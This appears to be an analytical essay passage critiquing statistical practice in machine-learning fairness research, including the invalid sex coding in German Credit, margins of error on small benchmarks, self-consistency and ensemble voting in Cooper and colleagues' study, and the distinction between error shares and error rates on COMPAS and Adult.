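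The two coded groups do differ in how often they repaid. Varley and Belle report that women were 27 percent more likely than men to be bad risks, which matches the counts under the old coding: 109 of 310 "women" (35 percent) and 191 of 690 "men" (28 percent). The extra bad loans exaggerate the gap between these percentages. If the bank's overall rate of bad loans was 5 percent and the oversampling was the same in both groups, the rates at the bank would have been about 6.2 and 4.5 percent. Even these rates compare a mixture of non-single women and single men with everyone else, rather than women with men.

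### Researchers still use the invalid column

Fabris and colleagues wrote in 2022 that fairness researchers had apparently not noticed the correction, and that experiments with the invalid column had appeared in the field's most reputable venues. They gave the survey of fairness datasets by Le Quy and colleagues as one example, and recommended that fairness research not use the column at all.

*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* and *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, all from 2026, still treat sex as a protected attribute in German Credit. The last paper separates financial features from those that reveal group membership. It excludes the personal status column from the financial features because that column encodes gender, but uses gender as the protected attribute.

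*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) justifies comparing men and women by citing the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Germany's General Equal Treatment Act. These laws are a good reason to want the comparison, but they don't make the column valid. The paper uses a shortened version of the data with nine features, one of them called "Sex", so a reader can't see the problem from that version alone. In a study in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants received a list of the dataset's features that likewise included "Gender".

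Gupta and colleagues also derive gender from the old categories. In one experiment, they assume that women benefit more than men from a loan they receive and repay. Because the "female" group includes single men, the experiment also assigns this extra benefit to some men.

As with COMPAS, one could argue that many of these papers only test an algorithm, and any two groups will do for that. Fabris and colleagues partly accept this argument because the wrong descriptions do not change the numbers that enter a model. But such a paper should then say that it compares code A92 with the other codes, and draw no conclusion about women.

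Szepannek and Lübke took a more transparent approach by deleting the column and inventing a protected attribute, which they called gender. They assigned borrowers with the two safer kinds of checking-account status to one gender and the rest to the other, then randomly switched the gender of up to half of them to weaken its association with account status. This let them test their method at different known strengths of association, but the results are not evidence about real women.

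### What age and foreign-worker status can support

Age is a more usable protected attribute than sex. It was not among the columns that needed correction, and it lists each borrower's age in years, from 19 to 75. A researcher can use it to test whether a model makes more mistakes about younger borrowers than older ones, among the people this bank chose to lend to.

The answer may depend on how the researcher divides borrowers by age. *findr* (2026), which uses the corrected data, puts the 190 people aged 25 or under in the younger group, and *CAFP* also divides the borrowers at 25. One version of AIF360's documentation puts 25-year-olds in the older group, while another puts them in the younger group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses four age bands, the oldest of which has only about 120 people.

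*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* compares borrowers between 25 and 60 with everyone else, which puts the youngest and oldest in the same group. If a model is too strict with the young and too lenient with the old, the errors could cancel out, and the researcher would find no gap.

Foreign-worker status is less useful. The old table had its two codes the wrong way round, so 96.3 percent of the borrowers appeared to be foreign workers, when the correct figure is 3.7 percent. Unlike the error about sex, this one is easy to fix, because each code still refers to one group. A paper that relied on the old table would have measured the size of the gap correctly but swapped the two groups. The larger problem is that only 37 borrowers were foreign workers, and only 4 of them had a bad loan. A test set with 30 percent of the data would contain about 11 foreign workers, about one of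 them with a bad loan. With one such borrower, the measured error rate on foreign workers' bad loans can only be 0 or 100 percent.

### How precisely can 1,000 loans measure a gap?

Suppose the sex column were correct. A researcher trains a model on 70 percent of the loans, tests it on the other 30 percent, and compares the share of bad risks it would accept among men and among women. This share is the false positive rate when "good" is the positive label.

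The result will vary by chance, depending on which borrowers happen to be in the test set. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For the difference between two proportions *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, measured on *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> people, it is

SE = √[ *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub> ].

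A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured difference. The numbers *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> include only people with the relevant label. In a test set of 300 borrowers, the false positive rate depends only on the bad risks, about 33 "women" and 57 "men".

If the model misjudges half of the bad risks in each group, the standard error is

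√(0.25/33 + 0.25/57) = 0.109,

and the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.109, or about 21 percentage points. A measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of 20 points in either direction.

The researcher could use cross-validation to test on all 1,000 loans, which would reduce the margin, but not by enough. The table also shows the result for an imaginary dataset of 300,000 loans with the same proportions.

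| Loans used for testing | Bad risks, "women" | Bad risks, "men" | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of German Credit | 33 | 57 | ±21 points |
| All of German Credit | 109 | 191 | ±12 points |
| 30% of 300,000 loans | 9,810 | 17,190 | ±1.2 points |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many people. Training more models does not shrink it. Cooper and colleagues trained a million models on German Credit, but all of them depend on the same 1,000 loans.

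Comparisons that use more of the data are more precise. False negative rates are measured on the good risks. There are more than twice as many good risks as bad ones, and models usually misclassify a smaller share of the good ones. If a model refuses 10 percent of the good risks in each group, the margin for the gap in false negative rates is about 9 points on the 30 percent test set. The difference in base rates between the coded groups uses all 1,000 labels. It is 7.5 points, with a margin of about 6, so it is probably not due to chance alone, even though it is not a difference between the sexes.

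The datasets in *findr* include the corrected German data and a much larger set of 233,154 car loans. The paper uses 20 percent of each for testing and compares borrowers up to age 25 with older ones. If we again assume that the model misjudges half of the bad risks, and that bad loans are equally common in both age groups, the margin is about 32 points for the German data and just over 2 points for the car loans.

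### Small samples can also create gaps

Many papers report the absolute size of a gap, without its direction. In a small dataset, the measured rates for two groups will almost never be identical, even if the model treats both groups equally. Because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative differences from canceling out, the average reported gap will be greater than zero.

*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, for example, tests a new method on ten random splits of German Credit, each with 20 percent of the data for testing. It reports the average absolute gap in the share of good risks that the model accepts.

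| Method | Average gap (points) | Standard deviation across splits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Reweighting the training data | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| New method, looser setting | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| New method, tighter setting | 6.3 | 4.7 |

Each test set contains about 40 good risks from the "female" group and 100 from the "male" group. If a model accepted exactly 90 percent of good risks in both populations, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 5.6 points and an average absolute size of about 4.5. The best result in the table is almost the same as that average, so the new method may have eliminated the gap or left some of it. On German Credit, the method's looser setting is only 1.1 points better than reweighting, and its tighter setting is slightly worse. Both differences could easily be due to chance, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that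 its method achieves a substantially lower gap.

The standard deviations measure how much the results vary across different splits of the same 1,000 people. They don't settle the question because they don't show how much the results would change with another 1,000 borrowers from the same bank.

### Failing to find a gap is not evidence of equality

Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if its 95 percent interval excludes zero. On a small dataset, this test can miss a serious gap. Suppose a model's true error rates on bad risks are 45 percent in one group and 55 percent in the other. With 33 and 57 bad risks in the test set, researchers would find a significant difference only about 15 percent of the time.

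*Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) shows how easy it is to misread such a result. The paper measures how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy and to its fairness between men and women. On Adult, the most biased feature is being a husband. On German Credit, the duration and amount of the loan improve accuracy without making the model less fair. Because it finds no pronounced conflict between fairness and accuracy, the paper infers that financial features in credit are more equally distributed across groups than the features that predict income.

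That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. German Credit has 1,000 records and the paper's version of Adult has 45,222, so estimates from German Credit are much less precise. The invalid sex column also puts men and women in both groups, which would tend to hide any association between sex and the other features. Both problems could make the German data look fairer than the Adult data even if the real differences between men and women were the same.

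A gap of zero can be misleading too. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* also tested an older method, which had no gap on German Credit in any of the ten splits. Its accuracy was exactly 70 percent each time. Since 70 percent of the loans are good, we would expect that accuracy from a model that accepts everyone. Such a model has no gap in error rates between any two groups, but it is useless to a lender.

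To support a claim of equality, a researcher needs an equivalence test. An ordinary test assumes that the gap is zero and rejects that assumption only if the data clearly contradict it. An equivalence test assumes instead that the gap is large enough to matter, and the data have to contradict that. The researcher chooses the largest acceptable gap before looking at the results, then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. The researcher can conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the acceptable range.

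How large a gap is acceptable is a value judgment that statistics cannot settle. It depends on how much a wrong decision harms the people affected, who may see that harm differently from the lender. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* used a tool that rated a model as fair if its result was within a specified threshold of the ideal. The threshold makes the value judgment explicit, but the rating is not yet an equivalence test, because a result on a small dataset can fall within the threshold by chance.

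Suppose the lender and the applicants agree on a margin of 5 points. With the 30 percent test set from German Credit, the 90 percent interval for the gap extends about 18 points in each direction, so even a measured gap of zero could not establish equivalence. With all 1,000 loans, it still extends about 10 points. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming that two groups with equal error rates are within 5 points of each other, a researcher would need about 1,700 bad risks from each group in the test set, but German Credit contains only 300 in total.

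## Does measured unfairness remain when many models are averaged?

Training more models on German Credit cannot make up for how few people it includes, but it can show how much a measured gap depends on which model a researcher happened to train. Cooper and colleagues studied this on all three benchmarks and several larger datasets in a paper published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024. They found that most gaps between groups were small when they looked at many models together.

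They found this while studying arbitrary predictions, which they illustrate with two defendants from the COMPAS dataset. They trained 100 logistic regression models on different samples of the same training data. All 100 made the same prediction for the first defendant. For the second, half predicted a new arrest and half did not, so the prediction would have depended on which model a court happened to use. A model's error rates would not reveal this, because they measure how often the model is wrong, not whether training it on a different sample would have changed its predictions.

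### How often do two models agree about a person?

Self-consistency is the probability that two models trained on different samples of the same data make the same prediction for a given person. To estimate it, a researcher trains *B* models and counts their votes. If *B*<sub>0</sub> models predict "negative" and *B*<sub>1</sub> predict "positive", then 2*B*<sub>0</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> of the *B*(*B* − 1) ordered pairs of models disagree. The estimate is therefore

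1 − 2*B*<sub>0</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub>/[*B*(*B* − 1)].

With 101 models, a vote of 51 to 50 gives 1 − 5,100/10,100, or 0.495. A vote of 100 to 1 gives 1 − 200/10,100, or 0.98, and a unanimous vote gives 1. The lowest value, 0.495, is slightly below one half because the formula only compares different models.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and variance is defined as the chance that two models disagree, self-consistency is one minus the variance. Domingos instead defined variance by comparing each model with the most frequent prediction. Cooper and colleagues avoid that definition because the most frequent prediction can depend on which models happen to be trained. For example, two more models could reverse a vote of 51 to 50.

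Self-consistency does not use the test labels, so errors in them cannot distort it, but it also cannot show whether a prediction is right. If all 101 models make the same mistake about someone, that person's self-consistency is still 1.

### Voting and abstaining

The study's algorithm collects predictions from 101 bootstrap models for each person in the test set. If a person's self-consistency is at least 0.75, the ensemble outputs the majority's prediction. Otherwise it abstains. With 101 models, this threshold requires a majority of at least 87 to 14. Cooper and colleagues call this method simple ensembling and note that the right threshold depends on the application.

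Simple ensembling can leave a large share of people without a prediction. A second version, super ensembling, therefore replaces each of the 101 models with a small ensemble that predicts by majority vote. On the three older benchmarks, each small ensemble contained 51 models, so one run used 5,151 models.

Suppose 60 percent of single models predict that a certain borrower will repay. Two randomly chosen models agree only 52 percent of the time, so the simple version abstains. If the 51 models in each small ensemble were independent, about 93 percent of the small ensembles would predict repayment, and two of them would agree about 87 percent of the time, so the super version would make a prediction. In practice, the effect is weaker because the 51 models all come from one bootstrap sample. The single models are as divided as before, but the super version makes more predictions because it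 averages away some of their disagreement before measuring it.

### What did the models show?

The study covers COMPAS, Adult, German Credit, a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, three tasks from Ding and colleagues' newer census data for California, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas. For each task, Cooper and colleagues trained logistic regressions, decision trees and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They repeated each experiment on ten random splits into training and test data, or five for the larger datasets, and reported results for 48 combinations of task, protected attribute and model type.

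On COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7 with random forests, so at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was close to one half. Predictions were almost equally arbitrary for White and non-White defendants. On the original Adult dataset (Old Adult in the study), most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were clearly less consistent for men than for women.

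In the study's tables, the columns labeled "FPR" and "FNR" add up to the total error, apart from rounding. For non-White defendants in COMPAS, for example, they are 18.0 and 19.0 percent, and the total error is 36.9 percent. They can add up this way only if both kinds of mistake are divided by everyone in the group, so the figures are false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole group, not error rates.

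The table shows the gaps between groups for random forests, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the gap in the false positive share and the second is the gap in the false negative share.

| Task and groups | Single models, on average | Simple ensemble | Super ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, White and non-White | 2.0 / 0.9 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 4.5 / 2.4 |
| Old Adult, women and men | 6.0 / 6.3 | 2.5 / 4.1 | 5.0 / 5.8 |
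| German Credit, women and men | 2.5 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 2.2 / 0.1 |
| Taiwan credit cards, women and men | 1.0 / 1.7 | 0.3 / 1.6 | 0.6 / 1.8 |
| Newer census data, employment, women and men | 6.0 / 1.2 | 5.9 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.8 |

Cooper and colleagues contrast these gaps with the much larger ones in other papers, and conclude that most benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness intervention. They name two exceptions, Old Adult and the comparison of women with men on the employment task in the newer census data. On the employment task, the models wrongly predicted that 15.5 percent of all women had a job, compared with 9.5 percent of all men. With logistic regression, the figures were 20.1 and 12.0 percent, and voting did not change that 8.1-point gap.

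The tables contain other gaps above 3 points, so calling these the two exceptions is somewhat generous. COMPAS has several after voting. In the newer income task, logistic regression had a gap of 4.0 points in the false positive share and 4.9 in the false negative share, and both remained after voting. The models overestimated women's incomes more often and underestimated men's more often. These differences mostly cancel out in the total error, which differed by less than one point, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed them.

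### German Credit has too few women

Cooper and colleagues removed the 310 borrowers in German Credit whose sex is uncertain. This was more careful than the approach in most papers, but only 92 of the remaining 690 borrowers are women. The researchers reserved 20 to 30 percent of the data for testing, so each test set contained about 18 to 28 women.

In their largest run, the researchers trained 1,001,000 models on this dataset, and the average errors for the two groups were 28.8 percent (±6.4) and 27.9 percent (±2.3). The larger spread is presumably for women, since there are so few of them. The averages differ by only 0.9 points, but the 95 percent margin of error for that difference would be about 10 points even if the researchers could have tested on all 690 borrowers at once. The result is therefore compatible with an error 11 points higher for women or 9 points higher for men.

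The study describes its German Credit results as indicating "statistical equivalence", but as we saw, the dataset is too small to establish that.

Abstention is also a problem. With decision trees, the simple ensemble made no prediction for 65 percent of each group. It predicted that 99.6 percent of the remaining women and 97.7 percent of the remaining men were good risks. This small gap means little because the ensemble rated nearly everyone it classified as a good risk, much like the earlier model that accepted every borrower.

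### What do the authors conclude, and what do they not claim?

Cooper and colleagues draw a conclusion mainly about research practice. Models trained on different random samples of the same data can have very different error rates for each group. Researchers who compare only a few models may therefore start with one that happens to have a large gap between groups, apply an intervention, and report an improvement that another random sample would have produced without it. Cooper and colleagues recommend re-examining earlier experiments that relied on a few models. They tried to reproduce many well-cited papers, but the code was almost always unavailable.

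They do not claim that machine-learning models are fair in general, or that a real and reliable gap is no cause for concern. They also do not treat a small gap as a reason to trust the models, since two groups can receive equally arbitrary predictions. If half of the predictions on COMPAS depend heavily on which sample the researcher drew, it's unclear how much value any fairness or accuracy measure has there.

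"Close to fair" also refers to errors, and the share of each group that receives a positive prediction still differs considerably. On COMPAS, a random forest predicted a new arrest for 48 percent of non-White and 35 percent of White defendants, on average. Among defendants for whom the simple ensemble made a prediction, the figures were 46 and 21 percent, so the gap grew from 13 to 24 points. On Old Adult, the gap was 20 points before voting and 17 or 19 afterwards. These models are not close to fair by the standard of demographic parity. A critic of that standard could reply that the gaps partly reflect different base rates, as in the loan example, but that reply depends on trusting the labels, and we have little reason to trust those in COMPAS.

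### Abstention leaves out the hardest cases

The study calculates an ensemble's errors only for people who receive a prediction, and those are the easier cases. On Old Adult, single random forests misclassified about 17 percent of people on average. The simple ensemble misclassified about 8 percent of the people it made predictions for, while the error rate among those it set aside was close to 40 percent.

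Abstaining could hide a gap in error rates between groups. Suppose that models are wrong about 5 percent of easy cases and 40 percent of hard ones, in both groups. Group A has 90 easy cases and 10 hard ones, and group B has 60 easy cases and 40 hard ones. If the models predict for everyone, the expected error is 8.5 percent in group A and 19 percent in group B. If the ensemble abstains on all the hard cases, the expected error on the remaining cases is 5 percent in both groups, but someone else must now decide 40 percent of group B's cases and 10 percent of group A's. Whether the whole process is fair depends on how those cases are decided.

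Men had more hard cases than women on Old Adult, where the simple ensemble of random forests abstained on 28 percent of men and 11 percent of women. Cooper and colleagues argue that it may be better to pass more cases from one group to a human than to make worse and more arbitrary predictions about that group. This is reasonable if the human decides more accurately or can gather more information, but the study could not test it because the datasets contain no second decision by a human.

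The objection is weaker for COMPAS. The simple ensemble abstained on about 54 percent of both groups, so it did not make the groups look equal by setting aside more people from one group. The super ensemble abstained on only 11 percent of each group, and its gaps were still below 5 points. Abstention cannot explain why the COMPAS gaps look small, because the average single model, which never abstains, had smaller gaps than either ensemble.

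### An average is not the model someone uses

Cooper and colleagues average each group's errors over the 101 models before comparing the groups, so opposite gaps cancel out, as in the earlier example of 100 models. This is partly why the gaps for single models are small, but a court that uses one model still gets that model's errors.

The authors answer that a bank could use the ensemble itself. It could store all 101 models, take a vote on each applicant and pass the uncertain cases to a clerk. The gap would then belong to a system that makes decisions, and it would vary less from one sample to another because voting averages out much of the random variation. This is a good answer for a bank willing to do it. A bank that trains one model and uses it for five years would still need to measure that model's gap, and a small average gap across many models would not justify ignoring a large gap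 in the one it uses.

Also, averaging can only remove differences that vary from one model to the next. If every model lacks the same important feature, or learns from labels with the same error, their vote will repeat the resulting mistakes. In the earlier formula, voting reduces the variance terms *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> but leaves the differences in noise and statistical bias largely unchanged. The gap therefore shrinks if the group with the higher error also had more variance, and grows if it had less.

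### Why averaging helps some groups more than others

Two studies of image recognition seem to conflict on whether averaging makes models fairer. Both use deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several neural networks trained on the same data. The networks differ mainly because of random choices during training, such as their starting values and the order of the training images.

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) found in *FAIR-Ensemble* that averaging networks helped most on the classes that single networks recognized worst. They trained 20 networks on images from 100 or 200 classes, such as animals and vehicles, and compared the ten classes that a single network recognized best with the ten it recognized worst. For one type of network, averaging raised accuracy from 44 to 57 percent on the worst classes and from 91.5 to 92.9 percent on the best. Overall accuracy stopped improving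 after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept rising as many more were added.

Most of these results concern kinds of objects rather than groups of people. Choosing the worst classes by a single network's accuracy may also exaggerate the gain, because some of those classes did badly by chance and would do better with any other network. In a more relevant test, networks had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 6 percent of the blond people in the data were men. The ensemble raised accuracy for blond men from 9 to 22 percent, but still misclassified nearly four in five of them.

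Ko and colleagues also ran a small check on the Adult dataset. Among high earners, averaging neural networks improved predictions for the category "Amer-Indian-Eskimo" by 2.5 percent, and averaging decision trees improved them for the category "Other" by 3.8 percent. These categories are small, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the image results.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, used protected attributes throughout and reached a less favorable conclusion. They trained 1,000 networks and tested ensembles of ten on 15 combinations of task and protected attribute, using two datasets of face images and one of chest X-rays. Averaging always improved overall performance, but it widened some gaps between groups, narrowed others, and left many about the same.

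Unfairness increased most when networks predicted from a photograph whether someone was at least 40 years old. On one collection of faces, the ensemble was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than a single network, but the gap between men and women in the share of positive predictions also grew by 2.2 points. The gap in the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate) grew by 1.7 points, because the ensemble was better than a single network at recognizing positive cases among men but not among women. When networks predicted gender instead, the gap in the true positive rate between age groups shrank by 0.7 points. So averaging can increase unfairness, but in these experiments the changes were modest and occurred mainly where single networks already had a substantial gap.

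The explanation that Schweighofer and colleagues propose is that networks disagree more about one group than another. If all the networks give the same answer, averaging changes nothing. If they differ, their individual mistakes can cancel out. To measure disagreement about a person, the authors take the probability *p*<sub>n</sub> that each of *N* networks assigns to the correct answer, and calculate

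log[(*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>N</sub>)/*N*] − (log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>N</sub>)/*N*.

If two networks both assign a probability of 0.6, the result is zero. If one assigns 0.9 and the other 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the result is 0.14. Averaging this quantity over a group shows how much that group could gain from an ensemble. The two groups differed considerably by this measure in the tasks where averaging the networks changed the gap, and differed little where it had no significant effect.

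That is only a correlation, so the researchers also created a dataset in which they controlled the disagreement. Networks had to distinguish T-shirts from shirts, and each input consisted of two pictures. For one group, the second picture was a copy of the first. For the other, it showed a different item of the same type, so some networks could learn to rely on the first picture and others on the second. Networks disagreed more about the second group, and only that group benefited from averaging. When the researchers gradually replaced the extra picture with random noise, the difference in disagreement shrank, and so did the effect on the gap. This is fairly strong evidence that unequal disagreement can cause unequal benefits, although there may be other causes in photographs of real people.

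The same explanation fits the results of Ko and colleagues. In one set of images, pairs of networks disagreed on 40 percent of the pictures from the classes they classified worst and only 8 percent from the classes they classified best. The worst classes had more to gain from averaging, so it narrowed the gap. In the age task, men already had better results and also gained more, so averaging widened the gap. Whether an ensemble is fairer than its members therefore depends on which group the members disagree about more.

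This also helps explain the results on tabular data. On Old Adult, models disagreed more about men, who also had the larger reported error shares, and voting reduced the gaps. On COMPAS, models disagreed about White and non-White defendants almost equally, so voting could do little to bring the groups closer, and the gaps grew slightly. The comparison is imperfect because the tabular models differ in their training samples, while the neural networks differ in their random choices. But it suggests that researchers should check how self-consistency differs between groups before expecting an ensemble to be fairer.

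If an ensemble widens a gap, Schweighofer and colleagues recommend Hardt and colleagues' method of setting a separate score threshold for each group. In the age task, this reduced the gap to the single networks' average and kept the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

### When many models agree

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) applies self-consistency to a real prison decision. Prison staff in Catalonia have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009, and judges consider its results when they decide on parole. The study uses records of about 17,500 releases from 2010 to 2019. Its label records whether the person returned to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime, which is more meaningful than whether they were arrested again.

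Singh and Castillo also changed what self-consistency measures. Cooper and colleagues trained the same type of model on different samples, while Singh and Castillo kept the training data fixed and searched for different models that were almost equally accurate and had similar gaps between groups. They found 78 simple scoring systems that add up points for a person's characteristics, and a prison could have justified using any of them.

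When the authors tested these models on people released in 2019, two models chosen at random agreed about 91 percent of the time on average, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of the people. But the authors prove that 78 models that are each wrong about 30 percent of people could agree as little as 57 percent of the time. The tested models gave quite different weights to the same characteristics, but mostly made the same predictions. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

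Earlier studies of COMPAS found much more disagreement between models. Singh and Castillo suggest this may be because they restricted their own models more tightly. For example, progress in rehabilitation could never increase a person's risk score. The difference is also partly due to the method, because models trained on the same data tend to disagree less than models trained on different samples. Still, the result shows that predictions of recidivism don't have to be arbitrary.

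For the remaining disagreements, the paper proposes giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, so a person counts as high risk only if every model rates them high risk. Unlike abstention, this produces a decision for everyone, and it follows the legal principle that doubt should favor the accused. The table compares this method with an ordinary scoring system and with a more complex model that outside auditors had recommended. The last column shows the largest difference in false positive rates between any two groups.

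| Method, tested on releases in 2019 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex model | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 points |
| Ordinary scoring system | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points |

Compared with the ordinary scoring system, the policy wrongly labels far fewer people as high risk but misses almost twice as many of those who return to prison. Choosing between these outcomes requires a human judgment about liberty and public safety.

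The high agreement also does not show that the predictions are fair. Singh and Castillo attribute the agreement to the models mostly making mistakes about the same people. When they do, a person who gets a wrong prediction from one model would get it from almost any other, so neither a vote nor the lowest-score policy would help.

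## Does the answer depend on how errors are counted?

Singh and Castillo compared groups by their false positive rates. Cooper and colleagues' tables instead give errors as a share of everyone in the group. Converting these shares into error rates makes the gaps on COMPAS several times larger and reverses the direction of one gap on Adult.

### A check on the published figures

A group's total error is a weighted average of its two error rates. If *p* is the base rate, then

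total error = (1 − *p*) × FPR + *p* × FNR.

The printed figures cannot be error rates, because the total error would then be a weighted average of the two and lie between them. In the study's largest run on COMPAS, which used 100,100 logistic regression models, the two figures are 14.0 and 19.2 percent, but the total error is 33.3 percent.

The paper defines the false positive rate in the usual way, but a procedure in its appendix may explain the difference. Cooper and colleagues describe averaging all errors over the test set, splitting the total into false positives and false negatives, and averaging separately for each group. This gives false positive and false negative shares rather than rates.

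Shares can mislead when few people in a group have the relevant label. In the study's version of Adult, about 11.4 percent of women earned more than $50,000, so no model could have a higher false negative share than that for women. Single random forests had a false negative share of 11.6 percent for men. A model that missed every high-earning woman would therefore seem slightly better for women than those forests were for men.

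Dividing errors by the size of the whole group is still the right method if, for example, a county wants to know how many of every 100 defendants it wrongly labels as high risk. But when the paper describes COMPAS and German Credit as close to parity, it is referring to equalized odds and equality of opportunity, which both concern error rates.

### From shares to rates

The tables contain enough information for the conversion. They list the share of each group that received a positive prediction, which is true and false positives together. Subtracting the false positive share and adding the false negative share gives the share with a positive label, which is the base rate. For non-White defendants, the logistic regression figures give a base rate of 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3, or 48.9 percent.

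The base rate is a property of the data, so it should not depend on the type of model. Across the three model types, it varies only from 48.9 to 49.0 percent for non-White defendants and from 38.8 to 38.9 percent for White defendants. The rate for White defendants also matches the 39 percent in ProPublica's file.

The false positive rate is the false positive share divided by one minus the base rate, and the false negative rate is the false negative share divided by the base rate. The table shows the average results for single models, in percent.

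| Data and model | Group | Base rate | False positive share | False positive rate | False negative share | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | Non-White | 48.9 | 14.7 | 28.8 | 18.3 | 37.4 |
| | White | 38.9 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 53.2 |
| COMPAS, random forest | Non-White | 49.0 | 18.0 | 35.3 | 19.0 | 38.8 |
| | White | 38.9 | 16.0 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 51.2 |
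| Old Adult, random forest | Women | 11.4 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 46.5 |
| | Men | 31.7 | 9.7 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 36.6 |
| Taiwan credit cards, random forest | Women | 21.0 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 63.3 |
| | Men | 24.2 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 62.0 |

With logistic regression on COMPAS, the false positive gap grows from 2 points to 8 and the false negative gap from 2 points to 16. Both gaps disadvantage non-White defendants, who are more likely than White defendants to be wrongly rated high risk if they are not arrested again, and less likely to be wrongly rated low risk if they are. The data include more than 6,000 people, so a 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

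On Old Adult, the false negative share was 6 points higher for men, but the false negative rate was 10 points higher for women. The share was higher for men only because nearly three times as many of them had high incomes that could be missed. Anyone worried about employers or lenders overlooking high-earning women would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the shares.

The gaps in the Taiwanese credit data are similar under either way of counting errors, and all are below 2 points. The result for German Credit remains uninformative. If both sexes had the same share of bad risks as the sample of 690, the 1.2-point gap in the largest run would grow to about 4 points, which is well within the margin of error for so few women.

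The choice of denominator also explains part of the contrast with ProPublica, which Cooper and colleagues single out for reporting much larger violations. ProPublica reported a 21-point gap in false positive rates. The same false positives make up 22 percent of all Black defendants and 14 percent of all White defendants, a gap of less than 8 points. Models trained on the data do have smaller gaps than Northpointe's scores, but the comparison should be 8 points with 21, rather than 2 with 21.

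### Voting looks different too

Some gaps in false negative rates are larger after voting and abstention. For random forests on COMPAS, the simple ensemble missed 27 percent of the non-White defendants with a new arrest and 54 percent of the White ones, counting only people for whom it made a prediction. That gap is 27 points, compared with 12 for single models and 17 for the super ensemble.

Whether the simple ensemble made predictions on Old Adult fairer depends on which errors are counted. It narrowed the gap between men and women in false positive rates from 10 points to less than 4, but widened the gap in false negative rates from 10 points to 17. The false negative rate fell from 37 to 29 percent for men and stayed at about 46 percent for women. The models disagreed more about men, so this fits the explanation that voting helps most where models disagree.

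We can also calculate the results for all high earners, including those on whom the ensemble abstained. Of every 100 high-earning women, it correctly predicted a high income for 32, wrongly predicted a low income for 27 and abstained on 41. For high-earning men, the corresponding figures were 42, 17 and 41. The ensemble abstained equally often on both groups, but it misclassified more of the women it did classify.

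### What remains of "close to fair"?

COMPAS and Old Adult are not close to fair under equalized odds, with or without voting among the models. The paper's broader claim that most benchmarks are close to fair therefore needs rechecking for each task, using rates instead of shares. The narrower claim that total error on COMPAS is almost the same for both groups still holds, with an error of about 33 percent under logistic regression.

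Cooper and colleagues also explain why the gaps on COMPAS should cancel out. Among 1,010 individual random forests, they found some that seemed unfair to each group, so the average was nearly fair. As evidence, they list the forests with the largest differences in each direction. In the forest that seemed to treat White defendants worst on false positives, 21.2 percent of White defendants and 17.4 percent of non-White defendants were false positives. Dividing these shares by the average base rates gives false positive rates of about 35 and 34 percent. In the most extreme forest in the other direction, the rates were about 17 percent for White and 39 percent for non-White defendants.

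So the forests at one end treated the groups about equally, and those at the other end treated non-White defendants much worse. The false negatives follow the same pattern. These conversions are approximate because base rates vary slightly between test sets, but the gaps cannot cancel out in an average, since nearly all of them are in the same direction.

The study's main finding about arbitrary predictions is unaffected, because self-consistency does not depend on how errors are counted. The warning about relying on a few models also holds. A researcher who trained only one of the forests above could have reported a gap in false positive rates of almost zero or of more than 20 points, depending on the forest.

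### Why equally reliable predictions have unequal error rates

A model can have different error rates for two groups without working badly for either. Suppose a lender can sort borrowers into only two types. In both groups, 80 percent of the safer type repay, and 20 percent of the riskier type do. Group A has 60 safer and 40 riskier borrowers, while group B has 30 safer and 70 riskier ones. The lender accepts the safer type.

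| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who would repay | 56 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Accepted borrowers who repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 12 of 44 (27%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
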